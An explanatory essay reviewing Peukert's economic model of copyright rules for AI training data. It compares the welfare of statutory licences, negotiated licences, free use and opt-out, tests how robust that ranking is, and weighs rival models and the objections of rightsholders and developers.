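In the next step, AI companies pay creators a royalty, set as a percentage of sales, and pass most of it on to users if competition is strong. The royalties go into a pool that, after administration costs, pays for works creators would otherwise stop making. Once μ reaches 1, a higher royalty raises prices without adding to the value of AI. The best rate is therefore the lowest one that keeps the stock fresh.

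Peukert then fills in the model with estimates for the United States. The estimate of AI's value comes from an experiment that offered people money to give up access, which implied that users gain about $97 billion a year beyond what they pay. The estimate of the fall in new works comes from Unsplash, and the administration cost, 10% of royalties, comes from the accounts of European collecting societies.

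| Rule | Total welfare per year |
|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | $98.8 billion |
| Negotiated licences, with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Free use | $79.8 billion |
| Opt-out | $73.9 billion |

Opt-out ranks last because it removes some works from training and, in the model, does not fund any new ones. Peukert stresses that the dollar figures are illustrations, not policy advice.

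### How firm is the ranking?

The gap between a statutory licence and free use depends mostly on m, the importance of fresh data. Peukert sets m at 0.5, so a 21% fall in new works lowers what users would pay by about 11%. He chose this value by reasoning that general knowledge ages slowly, not by measuring it. His formulas imply that free use would be better than the licence if m were below about 0.06, where the same fall would lower what users would pay by only about 1%. The true value could be above or below 0.06. The small model that Fan and colleagues trained without data from news publishers did no worse on changing facts, but other sites had probably repeated the news, which they couldn't have done if nobody had reported it.

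Administration costs matter less, because they would have to take up at least four-fifths of the royalties before free use did better. Peukert's 10% figure for these costs comes from 19 of the 163 collecting societies he identified, mainly large ones for music and printed works in Western Europe. Administering small payments to millions of bloggers would take a larger share of royalties, though probably not eight times as large.

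In Peukert's simulation, the royalty he calls modest takes roughly half of AI companies' sales. Administration costs $243 million, which at 10% of royalties implies a total of about $2.4 billion, and the companies keep about $2.3 billion. They can bear this because the model assumes nearly perfect competition and users who value AI at far more than its price, so the companies pass almost the whole charge on to users. A larger industry could raise the same sum at a lower rate.

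Even this pool may be too small, because it covers only the cost of the works that creators would otherwise not make, about a fifth of the total. A public authority can't tell a photograph taken for the royalty from one the photographer would have taken anyway, so it would have to pay for both. To cover the full cost of the extra works while paying every creator equally, the pool would need to be nearly five times as large.

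The model also assumes that paying creators restores the supply of new training data. The evidence from Italian operas supports this, as does research that Peukert cites showing that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it. But the Unsplash photographers weren't selling their pictures, and many DeviantArt artists were angry that nobody had asked their permission. A statutory licence would pay such people without asking them, and some might still not share new work.

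Peukert takes technical progress as given. He argues that allowing for it would probably make fresh data less important but would change the ranking only if royalties slowed innovation severely. That is a reasonable guess for a small royalty, but a royalty of half of sales could discourage investment much more, particularly if the companies couldn't pass the cost on to customers.

The ranking is weakest where it puts negotiated licences second. In the data behind the model, only 7 in 10,000 rightsholders opted in to unpaid AI training. Peukert's formula implies that a royalty of 3% of sales would raise this to 99%. But in Stratton's study of British books, nearly a third of owners had no contact details, so no royalty could have reached them. If developers couldn't clear even 3% of works, negotiated licences would fall behind free use in Peukert's simulation. A market that needed separate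 permission for every work would probably come last, below opt-out.

Opt-out may deserve a higher ranking, because the model leaves out licence income. Some news publishers block crawlers so that they can sell licences, and that income can pay for new work. The model also assumes that a right to refuse does nothing to reassure creators. Artists stayed away from DeviantArt after the site reversed its default, which partly supports that assumption. But the increase in activity on Graffiti Kingdom suggests that a clearer refusal might work better.

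### Models that reach other conclusions

Some economists doubt that training on people's work reduces its supply. In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, Gans (2024) models people who contribute, for their own reasons, to something everyone can use, such as a question-and-answer site. Each holds back a little in the hope that others will do the work. An AI trained on their contributions can produce similar ones, and in Gans's model this gives people more reason to make the contributions that take the most effort, which raises overall quality.

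Gans predicts better contributions, not more of them, so the fall in activity on question-and-answer sites doesn't refute the prediction. A useful test would be whether the remaining human answers are harder to write and more valuable than before. The model fits volunteers much better than illustrators who need to sell their work.

Lin summarises a model by Yang and Zhang (2024) in which the best policy depends on how much training data is available. In the model, strict copyright slows AI development and lowers welfare when data is abundant. This is compatible with Peukert's argument, since a developer can have plenty of old text and little new text. It suggests that a country could let developers train on existing works for free and charge only for works published after a certain date, an option Peukert also considers.

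Some legal scholars would require a licence only if the work is valuable for training, the owner would otherwise have good reason to withdraw it, and bargaining between the two sides fails or costs too much. Government documents, open-source manuals and most academic papers would not need a licence, because people would publish them anyway. Niche review sites, technical blogs and specialist forums often would, because they depend on visitors who may now read an AI summary instead.

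A selective licence would cost users much less than a royalty that supports every creator. But somebody would have to decide which sites are at risk, and owners would have a reason to threaten withdrawal to qualify. Small sites are also the hardest to find and pay. The approach seems most practical for fields with a modest number of identifiable sources, such as local news.

### Objections to a rate set by the state

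Rightsholders' objections to statutory licences are older than AI. Peukert revisits the 2001 ruling against Napster, a service that let people swap music files, in which an American appeals court declined to impose a compulsory royalty. The court reasoned that a royalty would have let Napster avoid penalties for infringement by paying a fee. It would also have forced record companies to deal with a business that had profited from their music without consent, and taken away their power to refuse or to negotiate the price.

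Peukert replies that a licence could cover only future works and leave past claims to the courts. He accepts that rightsholders would lose bargaining power and considers this an advantage. In his simulation, total welfare is $35 billion a year lower if rightsholders set the price in their own interest than under the best statutory rate, because users pay far more for AI. He also argues that each refusal makes training data less representative, a harm that the person refusing doesn't bear.

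The same simulation shows why rightsholders might not be persuaded. With negotiated licences and equal bargaining power, creators earn about $32 billion a year after the cost of their extra work. Under the statutory licence they earn about $3 million, because the rate only just covers that cost. The $32 billion figure is unrealistic because it assumes that nearly everybody signs a licence and that users keep paying high prices. But the rate in a statutory licence is a political decision, and an authority that followed Peukert's advice would keep creators' profits close to zero.

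His replies also concern money, but some people object for other reasons, as Gilbert O'Sullivan did to sampling. An author may not want to help build a model, however much they are paid. A statutory licence removes the right to refuse, which an opt-out protects.

Developers also object, since AI companies in Peukert's model earn the most in the short run when they pay nothing. Their complaint that fees entrench the largest companies is weaker against a royalty set as a percentage of sales. A mistaken rate could last a long time, though, because statutory licences are hard to undo. Peukert would rather set the rate slightly too high than too low, since a small excess does little harm, while a shortfall means fewer new works.

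Developers' best argument is that some rivals don't pay the royalty. In the model, every company pays the same royalty, so all of them can raise their prices together. An American or European developer competing with a free Chinese open-weight model might have to absorb the royalty instead, which would be ruinous at a rate of half of sales.
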